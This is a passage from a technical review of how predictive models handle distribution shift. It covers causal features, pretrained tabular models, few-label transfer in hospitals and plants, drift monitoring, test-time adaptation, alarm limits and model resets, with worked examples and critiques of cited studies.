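Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the tests did not meet the theory's assumptions. In the three datasets where causal features did worst by comparison, many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target had changed most. Many features not labelled causal had changed little or not at all.

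They illustrate the point with a simulation,

y = a·x + s·(bᵀr) + noise,

where x is a causal feature, r holds the other features, and s is 1 in the source condition. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the noise has variance 1, the source model with all features has an error of 1 + (1 − s)²·‖b‖² in the target condition. The model with x alone has an error of 1 + s²·‖b‖². Dropping r therefore pays only if s falls below one half, meaning that the relation loses more than half its strength or reverses. They tested s = 1, where all the features won, and s = −1, where x alone won.

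In this formula, however, r contributes to y in the same way as x does. The simulation shows that stable features are useful, whether or not they are causes. Machlanski and colleagues also acknowledge that a non-causal relation can be stable across all the conditions that matter in practice. Their reply therefore defends the theory but does not justify choosing features by causal role alone. Nastl and Hardt likewise say that their results cast doubt on whether the theory's assumptions are realistic, not on the theory itself.

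Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *When Shift Happens*. They argue that unmeasured factors often affect both the features and the target and differ between conditions. Suppose that emissions rise by 1 for each unit of load within every plant, but plants with a higher average load burn cleaner fuel, which lowers their emissions by 2 for each unit of average load. If the variance of load is 4 between plants and 1 within them, a regression on the pooled records gives a slope of −0.6 instead of 1. Adding each plant's average load as a feature restores the correct slope, even though average load does not itself cause emissions. Computing that average for a new plant requires no labels, but the link between average load and fuel has to hold there too.

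Reddy and colleagues also compared feature sets on eight TableShift datasets, averaging over five random settings of each method. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
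| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The arguably causal features did slightly better than all features for three of the five methods, but the most accurate combination was XGBoost with all the features.

Their measurements of concept shift are less convincing. They estimated how much information the condition gives about the target once the features are known, and reported values between 1.88 and 2.13 on seven of the eight datasets. That quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target, so the estimates must be wrong. Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence that concept shift is common.

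The choice of benchmark also affects whether causal features appear to help. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a benchmark is useful for testing causal methods only if some non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker in the target condition. They show that source and target accuracy are not strongly positively correlated in such benchmarks. Most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks come from TableShift, where the two accuracies do tend to rise together, so causal features had little opportunity to do better on those tasks.

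Some real cases favour invariant features. When Kostin and colleagues tested several methods on the light tunnel after a strong intervention, the model trained on all the source data had the highest error. They say plain training so often does better elsewhere because the source conditions seldom identify the invariant set, and because invariant features may predict poorly in the next condition. Nastl and Hardt also point to earlier work suggesting that causal methods help to predict hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. That change resembles the sensor offset because it alters how the features are recorded.

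An operator without target labels therefore has good reason to drop a sensor that is about to change, such as one due for replacement. These data give little support for dropping every sensor that is not a cause of the target.

### Pretrained tabular models

Pretrained models such as TabPFN have not removed the problem. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared TabPFN v2 with six other models on nine datasets from TableShift and from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate shift and concept shift, though the gap was smaller under covariate shift. Across four performance measures, TabPFN v2 ranked 4.25 out of seven on average, behind XGBoost at 2.25 and CatBoost, another tree-based model, at 2.0.

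Dataset size may explain part of this gap. The researchers used up to 50,000 records per dataset, but TabPFN v2 was built for about 10,000. They recommend TabPFN v2 for small datasets with covariate shift and balanced classes.

They also tested what happens when features disappear after training, such as when a new machine lacks some of the old one's sensors. The table gives results before and after they removed a fifth of the features and filled in the missing values. Higher accuracy and lower regression error are better.

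| Model | Accuracy, two classes: before | After | Regression error: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.842 | 0.766 | 0.922 | 1.155 |
| CatBoost | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.902 | 1.152 |
| Simple neural network | 0.805 | 0.781 | 0.997 | 1.025 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.928 | 0.974 |

When features were missing, TabPFN v2's regression error rose by 5 percent, while the errors of the two tree-based models rose by more than 25 percent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that TabPFN v2 is especially vulnerable to missing features, but these figures don't support that as a general rule.

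*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models on three TableShift datasets without fine-tuning or target labels. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.003 to 0.060 lower in the target condition than in the source condition, depending on the dataset. Models with a higher source AUC also tended to have a higher target AUC, as TableShift had found for older models.

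Some of these gaps may be noise. One dataset, on home-equity loans, had only 278 records in its source test set, so an AUC of about 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The study also included no tree-based model, so it does not show whether pretrained models now perform as well as XGBoost under shift.

Adapting a pretrained model can make it worse. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) refitted a small part of TabPFN to protect the groups on which it performed worst. Across three transfers between US states, the refit raised the average score from 78.2 to 78.5 and the worst group's score from 64.2 to 68.3. But in the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, the average fell from 79.7 to 78.7 and the worst group's score from 71.9 to 66.4. The untouched model's worst-group score was highest in this transfer,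 so the refit had less room to improve it. Another version of the method did not lower the worst group's score and nearly matched the untouched model's average.

Results are better when a second model only corrects the first one's errors. In simulations of concept shift, *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* (2026) fitted one model to the source data and a second to the first one's errors on the target data. The sum of their predictions generally beat a model fitted only to the target data. This is similar to keeping the old slopes and refitting the constant, except that the correction can vary with the inputs.

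### A new hospital with 64 labelled patients

*AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied transfer between intensive care units when few labels are available. It used networks pretrained on patients' monitor signals at one hospital to predict 20 kinds of event at another. Each task had 64 labelled patients, half of whom had the event.

A candidate in their method is a complete recipe: which pretrained network to use, how much of it to refit, how to weight the patients, and whether to add other medical records. AutoAdapt scores each recipe on patients held out from its fitting. It also considers how related the source and target tasks are, how far the inputs have shifted, and whether a recipe's advantage survives the removal of any one positive patient. It then calculates a set of weights and mixes them with a default recipe chosen in advance:

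final weights = ρ · (weights from the labels) + (1 − ρ) · (default recipe),

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the comparison seems. If the labels cannot support a comparison, ρ is 0 and the default stays in place.

Such caution makes sense because an AUC measured on 32 positive and 32 negative patients has a standard error of about 0.07. On six main tasks, AutoAdapt averaged an AUC of 0.701, compared with 0.656 for the best other method, and it came first in five. That gain is smaller than the standard error of a single recipe's score, so picking the highest-scoring recipe would be unreliable.

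In a harder test at another hospital, each task had only one to six positive patients for adaptation. With three positive patients, moving one from the top of the ranking to the middle lowers the AUC by 0.17. AutoAdapt still had the highest average on all six tasks.

These results support combining several refits when labels are few, but they probably overstate the gain. Wang and colleagues developed the method using data from both hospitals, and they did not make all of its overall design choices using the adaptation patients alone. In four of the six main tasks, the selected combination used other medical records as well as the monitor signals, which may explain part of the improvement.

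### Industrial processes and time series

The industrial evidence is weaker. Yang and colleagues' tests on polyethylene grades and the flow facility have no target-only baseline, so they can't detect negative transfer. Zhao and colleagues' results show that the effect of transfer depends on the kind of shift. Matching latent variables improved their dynamic models on three processes but made them worse in the wastewater simulation, where the target's own distribution had changed.

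Whether to refit depends on the model. With 1,000 new simulations, Pochinapeddi and colleagues' old airflow network, left unchanged, had errors nine times as high as a network trained from scratch when only the wing shapes changed, and five times as high when the flow model changed too. Fine-tuning the whole network beat training from scratch by 28 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second. For Jerome and Simon's pretrained forecasting models, by contrast, low-rank updates hurt more often than they helped. One likely reason is that the forecasting models could respond to recent history without refitting, while the airflow network had no such information.

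### When target labels choose the model

A method can seem to work without target labels when its developers used those labels to choose its settings. Liu and colleagues measured this effect for the transfer from California to Puerto Rico. Three rules for choosing settings from source data alone gave nearly the same results, while choosing by accuracy on target data substantially improved both DRO and tree-based models. If a study tunes its new method on target data and the ordinary model on source data, the target labels may account for the whole difference in performance.

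In the two-sensor example, suppose a method averages the two source predictors, giving weight w to x1 + 0.5·x2 and 1 − w to 2·x1. After the sensor offset, the best weight is one third, with an error of 0.83. After a real rise of 2 in y, the best weight between 0 and 1 is 1, with an error of 1.5. The inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so no rule could find the best weight in both without target labels. A study that reports both errors must have used target labels, even if it never trained on them.

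Using target labels to choose a model is reasonable when an operator will have them too. The study then has to count those labels in the label budget, give every baseline the same labels, and measure the final error on separate labeled data.

Nastl and Hardt tuned each algorithm on source data, but the main accuracy they report for each feature set is the best that any algorithm achieved on the target data. An operator without target labels could not have known which algorithm to pick. Every feature set had the same advantage from this selection, so it is unlikely to explain why using all the features worked best.

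The gap between source and target performance can mislead too, because the target condition may simply be harder to predict. Liu and colleagues therefore also use the *relative regret*,

(error of the source model in the target condition) / (lowest achievable error there) − 1.

For example, suppose a model's error rate rises from 10 to 20 percent under a new condition. If the best possible model for that condition has an error rate of 19 percent, the relative regret is 5 percent and transfer can reduce the error only slightly. If the best possible rate is 10 percent, the relative regret is 100 percent.

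Liu and colleagues found that the regret was small on five popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups. Tests on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how a method handles severe concept shift. Loza and colleagues report only the gap, so we can't tell from their results whether the model failed to transfer or the prediction problem was harder.

### Results by kind of shift

| Kind of shift | Target labels | What helped | What failed | Strength of evidence |
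|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly covariate shift | None | Ordinary models with all features, ranked by source accuracy | Robust training gave no consistent gain | Moderate: many tabular tasks, but few with a clearly isolated covariate shift |
| Mostly concept shift | None | No algorithm consistently; a missing feature helped in one case | Ranking models by source accuracy; keeping only causal features | Strong for records about people, weak for industry |
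| Large change in how some features arise or are recorded | None | Invariant features | Pooling all the source data | Moderate: theory, simulations and a laboratory device |
| Concept shift between California and Puerto Rico | 250 added for training | Labels from the group where the relation changed most | Rebalancing methods, even with settings chosen on target data | Weak: one case study |
| Mixed shift between hospitals | 64 patients, or as few as one positive | A weighted combination of refits | Relying on one fixed refit | Weak to moderate: one study, with results from its development data |
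| New process mode or measuring instrument | None | Matching latent variables in dynamic models | Matching when the target's distribution had changed | Weak: four processes, two of them simulated |
| New wing shapes, with or without new physics | 1,000 | Fine-tuning all or half of the network | Keeping it untouched; refitting only normalisation and the last layer | Moderate: large differences, but one simulated system |
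| New time series for a pretrained forecaster | Varied | Often, leaving the model untouched | Low-rank updates on 11 of 30 datasets; full fine-tuning on very little data | Moderate: many datasets, but no isolated kind of shift |

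## What happens when detection and adaptation run together?

In a running plant, an alarm can trigger a refit, which changes the errors the monitor tracks. Detection and adaptation together can therefore fail in ways that neither would alone.

### A system with slow and fast learning

Boca de Giuli and colleagues designed a system that combines detection and adaptation, and tested it on a simulated district heating network in which a central station sends hot water to five consumers. The model predicts 17 temperatures and flows from the supply temperature and the five consumers' heat demands.

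The slow part is an ensemble of neural networks, one for each known operating condition. For every new reading, the system computes T²ᵢ, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the current inputs and the training inputs of network i. It then weights each network's prediction in proportion to 1/T²ᵢ. If the T² values for two networks are 6 and 54, the weights are 90 and 10 percent. Values of 600 and 5,400 would give the same weights, even though the inputs would be far from both networks' training data, so the weights can't be used to detect a new condition.

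A separate monitor does that. It periodically collects a batch of readings and makes up to two checks:

- Errors: If at least 99.73 percent of the ensemble's errors are within their T² limit, the system keeps the ensemble.
- Inputs: If the errors fail, the monitor compares the inputs with each known condition. If they match none, the system trains a new network and adds it. If they match one, the process itself must have changed, so the system discards the whole ensemble and starts again.

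The fast part is a Gaussian process, a method that predicts from the most similar stored examples. Every five minutes, it learns the ensemble's errors from the latest 24 to 48 readings and adds its estimate of the next error to the ensemble's next prediction.

In the experiment, the first network learned from a week with heat demands of 100–300 kW. Its fit index, which is 100 for a perfect match, was 71.2 on a similar day. When demands rose to 150–350 kW, the index fell to 26.3 and both checks failed, so the system trained a second network on another week of data. The table gives the fit over two further days, one in each condition.

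| Model | Fit index |
|---|---|
| First network alone | 48.6 |
| Second network alone | 42.0 |
| One network trained on both weeks | 42.1 |
| Plain average of the two networks | 54.1 |
| Distance-weighted ensemble | 69.5 |
| Gaussian process alone, latest readings | 67.8 |
| Gaussian process alone, all readings | 60.5 |
| Ensemble with Gaussian process correction | 92.9 |

Distance weighting was clearly better than plain averaging. The network trained on both weeks is a doubtful baseline, since it did worse than the first network despite having twice the data. The fast correction brought the largest gain, but it used the true outputs every five minutes. Adding the last observed error to the next prediction might have achieved much of that gain, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

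Each new network needed a week of readings at five-minute intervals, or 2,016 labelled records, and the supply temperature had to vary over its full range during that week. A laboratory that analyses three samples a day would need 22 months to produce that many labels. The slow part therefore suits quantities that a plant measures online.

The error check also looks too strict. A day has 288 readings, so a single reading over the limit brings the share within the limit below 99.73 percent. If readings were independent, 54 percent of normal days would fail the check, and the system would discard a good ensemble on any of those days when the inputs looked familiar. Allowing three readings over the limit would reduce the failures to less than 1 percent of normal days. The experiment did not measure the false alarm rate or test the rule for discarding the ensemble.

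In the two-sensor example, the system would respond badly to both harmful changes. After the hidden change, the errors are abnormal but the inputs are familiar, so the system would discard the whole model when only the constant is wrong. After the sensor offset, both checks would fail given enough readings, and the system would train a new model on the faulty sensor's readings, treating the fault as a new season.

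### When adaptation absorbs a fault

Fault detectors that adapt during use carry the same risk. A common way to adapt a neural network, adaptive batch normalisation, rescales the signals inside it using the mean and spread of each new batch. If a fault lasts for the whole batch, the rescaling can remove its effect on those signals. In the two-sensor example, recentring every batch would remove the entire offset from x2 − 2·x1, the signal that best reveals it.

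Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, tried to keep adaptation from learning to reproduce faults by dividing the variables into two groups. Control variables describe how the plant is being run, and their method, TARD, treats changes in them as new operating conditions. Sensor measurements describe how the plant responds. An autoencoder, trained on healthy source data and then frozen, takes both groups as inputs but reconstructs only the measurements. A small second network learns from a few healthy target readings to correct the reconstruction, and rescales itself with each new batch. Because its only inputs are the control variables, it can't learn to reproduce a fault that appears only in the measurements.

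TARD was tested on two datasets from facilities that handle mixed flows of air and liquid. Each fault case had 2,500 healthy target readings for adaptation in the Cranfield University dataset and 500 in the PRONTO dataset. The table gives the AUC. The middle column shows the better score from two other methods, adaptive batch normalisation and a method that matches distributions with a kernel distance.

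| Fault | No adaptation | Better of two other methods | TARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield: air line blockage | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Cranfield: water line blockage | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Cranfield: blocked separator input | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Cranfield: open bypass | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Cranfield: slugging (uneven flow) | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cranfield: pressurised line | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
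| PRONTO: air leakage | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| PRONTO: air blockage | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| PRONTO: diverted flow | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

TARD improved detection substantially for three of the nine faults. Sun and Fink emphasise larger gains in F1-score, but those are hard to interpret because faults take up most of the Cranfield recordings. For the air line blockage, TARD's F1-score rose from 0.43 to 0.70. Based on the fault times listed in the paper, a detector that raised an alarm on every reading would have scored about 0.80. It would also have beaten TARD on the blocked separator input and the open bypass.

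The separation fails when a fault changes a control variable. In both facilities, the control variables include the measured inlet flows of air and water, which a blocked or leaking line can alter. This may be why TARD gained nothing on the Cranfield air line blockage, although it did very well on the PRONTO air leakage. A controller can cause the same problem if it speeds up a pump to make up for a leak, because TARD then adapts to the higher speed, which is a symptom of the fault. The opposite error, treating a harmless change as a fault, occurs when a change such as a new raw material appears only in the measurements and not in the control variables.

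*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the method on industrial pumps. The model was trained on one pump, then adapted to each of four others with three months of that pump's healthy data. The adapted model flagged all seven recorded seal faults 1 to 14 days before operators reported them, while the unadapted model flagged three. Adaptation cut the false alarm rate on one pump from 15 to 2 percent. On another pump, at a different site, it raised the rate from zero to 7 percent, so the early warnings there may partly be luck. The "control" variables included shaft power and pressure head, which can change as a pump wears. Treating them as controls did not matter for seal faults but could hide a worn impeller.

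Another safeguard is to limit what the detector can learn from. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) describes an alarm threshold that follows gradual drift in the fault score but does not adjust to large jumps. This keeps sudden faults from shifting the threshold, but a fault that develops slowly enough can still shift it.

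### Why the monitor needs a frozen model

Adaptation such as bias updating can hide a change from a monitor that tracks the corrected errors. Suppose an operator in the two-sensor example corrects each prediction by a moving average of past errors that gives the newest error a weight of 0.2. After the hidden change, the average corrected error falls from 2 to 0.2 within ten labels, so the monitor has little time to detect the change. If the same change develops evenly over 200 labels, the average corrected error never exceeds 0.05, which is 0.07 standard deviations. The uncorrected model's average error still grows to 2 and stays there.

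Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found that correcting forecasts can hide a lasting change from a monitor of forecast errors. They gave three pretrained forecasting models a filter that kept correcting the forecasts as true values arrived. After a lasting artificial change, a monitor of the frozen models' errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. The same monitor raised no alarms when applied to the corrected forecasts' errors. Boca de Giuli and colleagues avoid this problem between refits because their chart uses the ensemble's errors before the fast correction.

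Adaptation may also not be worth the effort. With realistic label delays, the filter made the forecasts worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons. A different correction method did better on most of the same data, so this result is stronger evidence against that filter than against adaptation in general.

Han and colleagues also found a cause of false alarms unrelated to adaptation. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true values, and one unusual value affected 96 errors in a row. This overlap violates the assumption of exchangeable errors on which a conformal martingale's false-alarm guarantee depends. In a simulation where nothing changed, a martingale that should have raised a false alarm in about 3 of 60 runs did so in 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a fixed, correct model but left far fewer tests.

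### Monitoring an adapting classifier without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier using only unlabelled inputs, for example by making its predictions more confident. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor such a classifier by flagging inputs on which its confidence is low. At any time,

error rate = P(flagged) − P(flagged but right) + P(not flagged but wrong).

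Only the first term is observable without labels. They replace the second with its value in the source condition and drop the third, which gives a lower bound:

error rate ≥ P(flagged now) − P(flagged but right in the source condition).

For example, suppose the classifier flagged 10 percent of source inputs, made up of 6 percent it got wrong and 4 percent it got right. If it now flags 30 percent, its error rate is at least 26 percent. The monitor averages this bound over time, uses a confidence sequence to account for sampling error, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds the original model's source risk plus a tolerance.

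The bound assumes that the rate of unnecessary flags has not risen, on average, by more than the current rate of missed errors. Checking this assumption requires labels, and it limits false alarms but does not ensure detection. Like any monitor without labels, this one can't detect a change in P(Y given X) if P(X) stays the same.

Updating the classifier also changes how often it is right at a given confidence level. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the new classifier on 1,000 stored, labelled source records and choose the confidence threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Using 100 records worked nearly as well.

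With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a permitted false alarm rate of 20 percent, the monitor detected severe image noise in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on unshifted photographs or on satellite images where the error stayed within the tolerance. When noise increased gradually, it raised the alarm somewhat later than a monitor with labels did. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that this delay may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

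The monitor also detected *collapse*, in which an adapting classifier assigns every input to the same class. For this test, the learning rate was deliberately set too high to cause collapse. A collapsed classifier may be very confident, so a fixed confidence threshold could miss the failure. But the classifier also gets most of the stored source records wrong, so the recalibrated threshold should flag nearly everything.

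### Setting the alarm limit

The best alarm limit depends on how much harm false and late alarms do. Suppose the operator of the two-sensor plant measures y once a day, raises an alarm when a single error exceeds the limit, and expects one sensor offset a year. The table gives the harm in days of running on bad predictions and the limits in standard deviations of the normal error.

| Limit | False alarms per year | Days to detect the offset | Yearly cost if a false alarm costs 0.2 days | If it costs 1 day | If it costs 5 days |
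|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 16.6 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 20.2 | 86.6 |
| 2.5 SD | 4.5 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 29.9 |
| 3 SD | 1.0 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 22.7 |

The usual three-sigma limit is the best of these only when false alarms are expensive. If an alarm just prompts someone to take another sample, a tighter limit costs less.

More labels can shorten the delay without adding false alarms. If the operator averages two measurements a day and keeps the three-sigma limit, detection takes 6.3 days instead of 17.7. The 365 extra labels prevent 11.4 days of bad predictions, so they are worthwhile if a label costs less than about a thirtieth of what a day of bad predictions costs. Taking extra samples only after an input alarm may be cheaper, but some routine labels are still necessary because the hidden change never causes a real input alarm.

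An alarm alone doesn't justify retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) compares the cost of keeping an outdated model with the cost of retraining it. If a plant's model has become inaccurate only at a rarely used load, retraining gains little. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds future performance to the calculation, so the operator also has to estimate how long the new condition will last.

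If only the constant needs refitting, the operator can work out how many labels to buy. Let c be the cost of a label, v the cost of one unit of squared error in a prediction, and H the number of predictions before the next change. With n labels, the avoidable cost is n·c + 0.5·H·v/n, which is lowest at

n = √(0.5 · H · v / c).

With 10,000 predictions and a label that costs as much as 50 units of squared error, the best number is 10.

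### Between the alarm and the refit

Until the refit is ready, the operator can keep the old predictor, switch to a simpler one, or apply a quick correction. The table gives the expected squared errors in the two-sensor example.

| Temporary measure | False alarm | Sensor offset | Hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Fall back on 2·x1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Correct the constant with 1 new label | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
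| Correct the constant with 5 new labels | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The fallback helps only if x2 is the problem. One new label does at least as well in every column, and five do much better unless the alarm was false. The labels have to be new because the reading that triggered the alarm was unusual by definition. After a false alarm at three standard deviations, correcting the constant by that reading's error would raise the squared error from 0.5 to at least 5.0. Where predictions matter for safety or compliance, the safest fallback is direct measurement, such as a stack analyser for a gas turbine.

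The operator should also widen the prediction intervals. An interval of ±1.4 contains 95 percent of the true values in the source condition. Keeping that coverage requires ±2.2 after the offset and ±3.2 after the hidden change, but the operator can't tell which width is needed without labels. With 19 new labels, an interval that extends above and below the prediction by the largest absolute error among them has a 95 percent chance of containing the next value, provided conditions stay the same.

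Fault detectors need a different response. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending fault decisions after a change of regime, retraining on data from the new normal condition, and then resuming. If the plant records its settings, a planned change can trigger retraining before false alarms build up. But someone has to confirm that the new data are normal, and the plant has no automatic fault detection until decisions resume. Keeping the old detector running and having a person review its output would reduce the risk of missing a fault during that time.

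### Recalibrating the monitor

After a refit, the old control limits describe a model that is no longer in use. Boca de Giuli and colleagues recompute the limits from the new ensemble's errors on held-out data from every known condition. When they added the second network, the error limit rose from 187.5 to 1,027.2. The two values measure distance from different reference errors, so the monitor did not necessarily become five times less sensitive, but they didn't test whether the new limit would still catch a harmful change. Both limits are far above the roughly 38 that normally distributed errors would give, and each depends on a few extreme readings.

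With few labels, the limits have to be wider. If an operator uses the same ten labels to correct the constant and to estimate the spread of the errors, three-sigma limits give false alarms on about 2 percent of readings instead of the intended 0.27 percent. Widening the limits to 4.3 estimated standard deviations restores the intended rate.

The operator should also reset any running average or betting wealth, since it reflects the old model's errors. But each reset starts another test, so the operator has to divide the permitted false alarm rate among the resets, which makes alarms slower.

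The tolerance, in contrast, should stay tied to the original source risk, as in Schirmer and colleagues' monitor, because small losses can accumulate if each refit sets a new baseline. The coal power station's rule triggered an update when the error doubled. If each update reset the baseline to the latest error, the error could grow eightfold over three updates.

### When to restore an earlier model

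An operator who keeps old models can return to them when an old condition comes back or an update goes wrong. Suppose an overhaul reverses the hidden change after the operator has added 2 to the model's constant. The updated model now predicts 2 too high, and the original is right again. Comparing both on two new labels would correctly pick the original 98 percent of the time.

Most of the evidence on adapting without labels comes from image classifiers that adapt for a long time. The simplest safeguard is to restore the original weights at fixed intervals. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) instead restores them when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes compared with their recent average. It resets the layers nearest the output first, and resets more layers when the concentration is more severe.

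On the hardest of three streams of corrupted photographs, one adaptation method was 12.5 percent accurate without resets, 15.4 percent with periodic resets and 22.2 percent with the new scheme. On the easiest stream, all three accuracies were between 49.7 and 51.4 percent. The scheme also includes a penalty that helps recover useful parameters after a reset, but the timing of resets and the use of partial resets mattered most. In a separate test on the hardest stream, the full scheme was 21.4 percent accurate. Accuracy was 17.2 percent with resets at fixed intervals and 16.0 percent when every reset was complete.

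A change in the true mix of classes can also concentrate the predictions and trigger an unnecessary reset. Lim and colleagues found that such resets did no harm and even raised accuracy in one test. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by re-classifying a stored set of samples with the current model and resetting the model if too many samples fall into one class. Neither check applies directly to a model that predicts a number, such as a soft sensor.

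Automatic resets can be dangerous if they make the model learn faster. In Han and colleagues' system, an alarm reset the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty, which made the filter respond more strongly to the newest errors. A brief disturbance in weather data then made the forecasts diverge with two of the three pretrained models. With immediate labels, removing this reset reduced the number of runs that diverged from 60 to 1 out of 450. With delayed labels, only two or three diverged with or without it. Lim and colleagues' resets instead undo recent learning and bring the model back toward a version that worked before.
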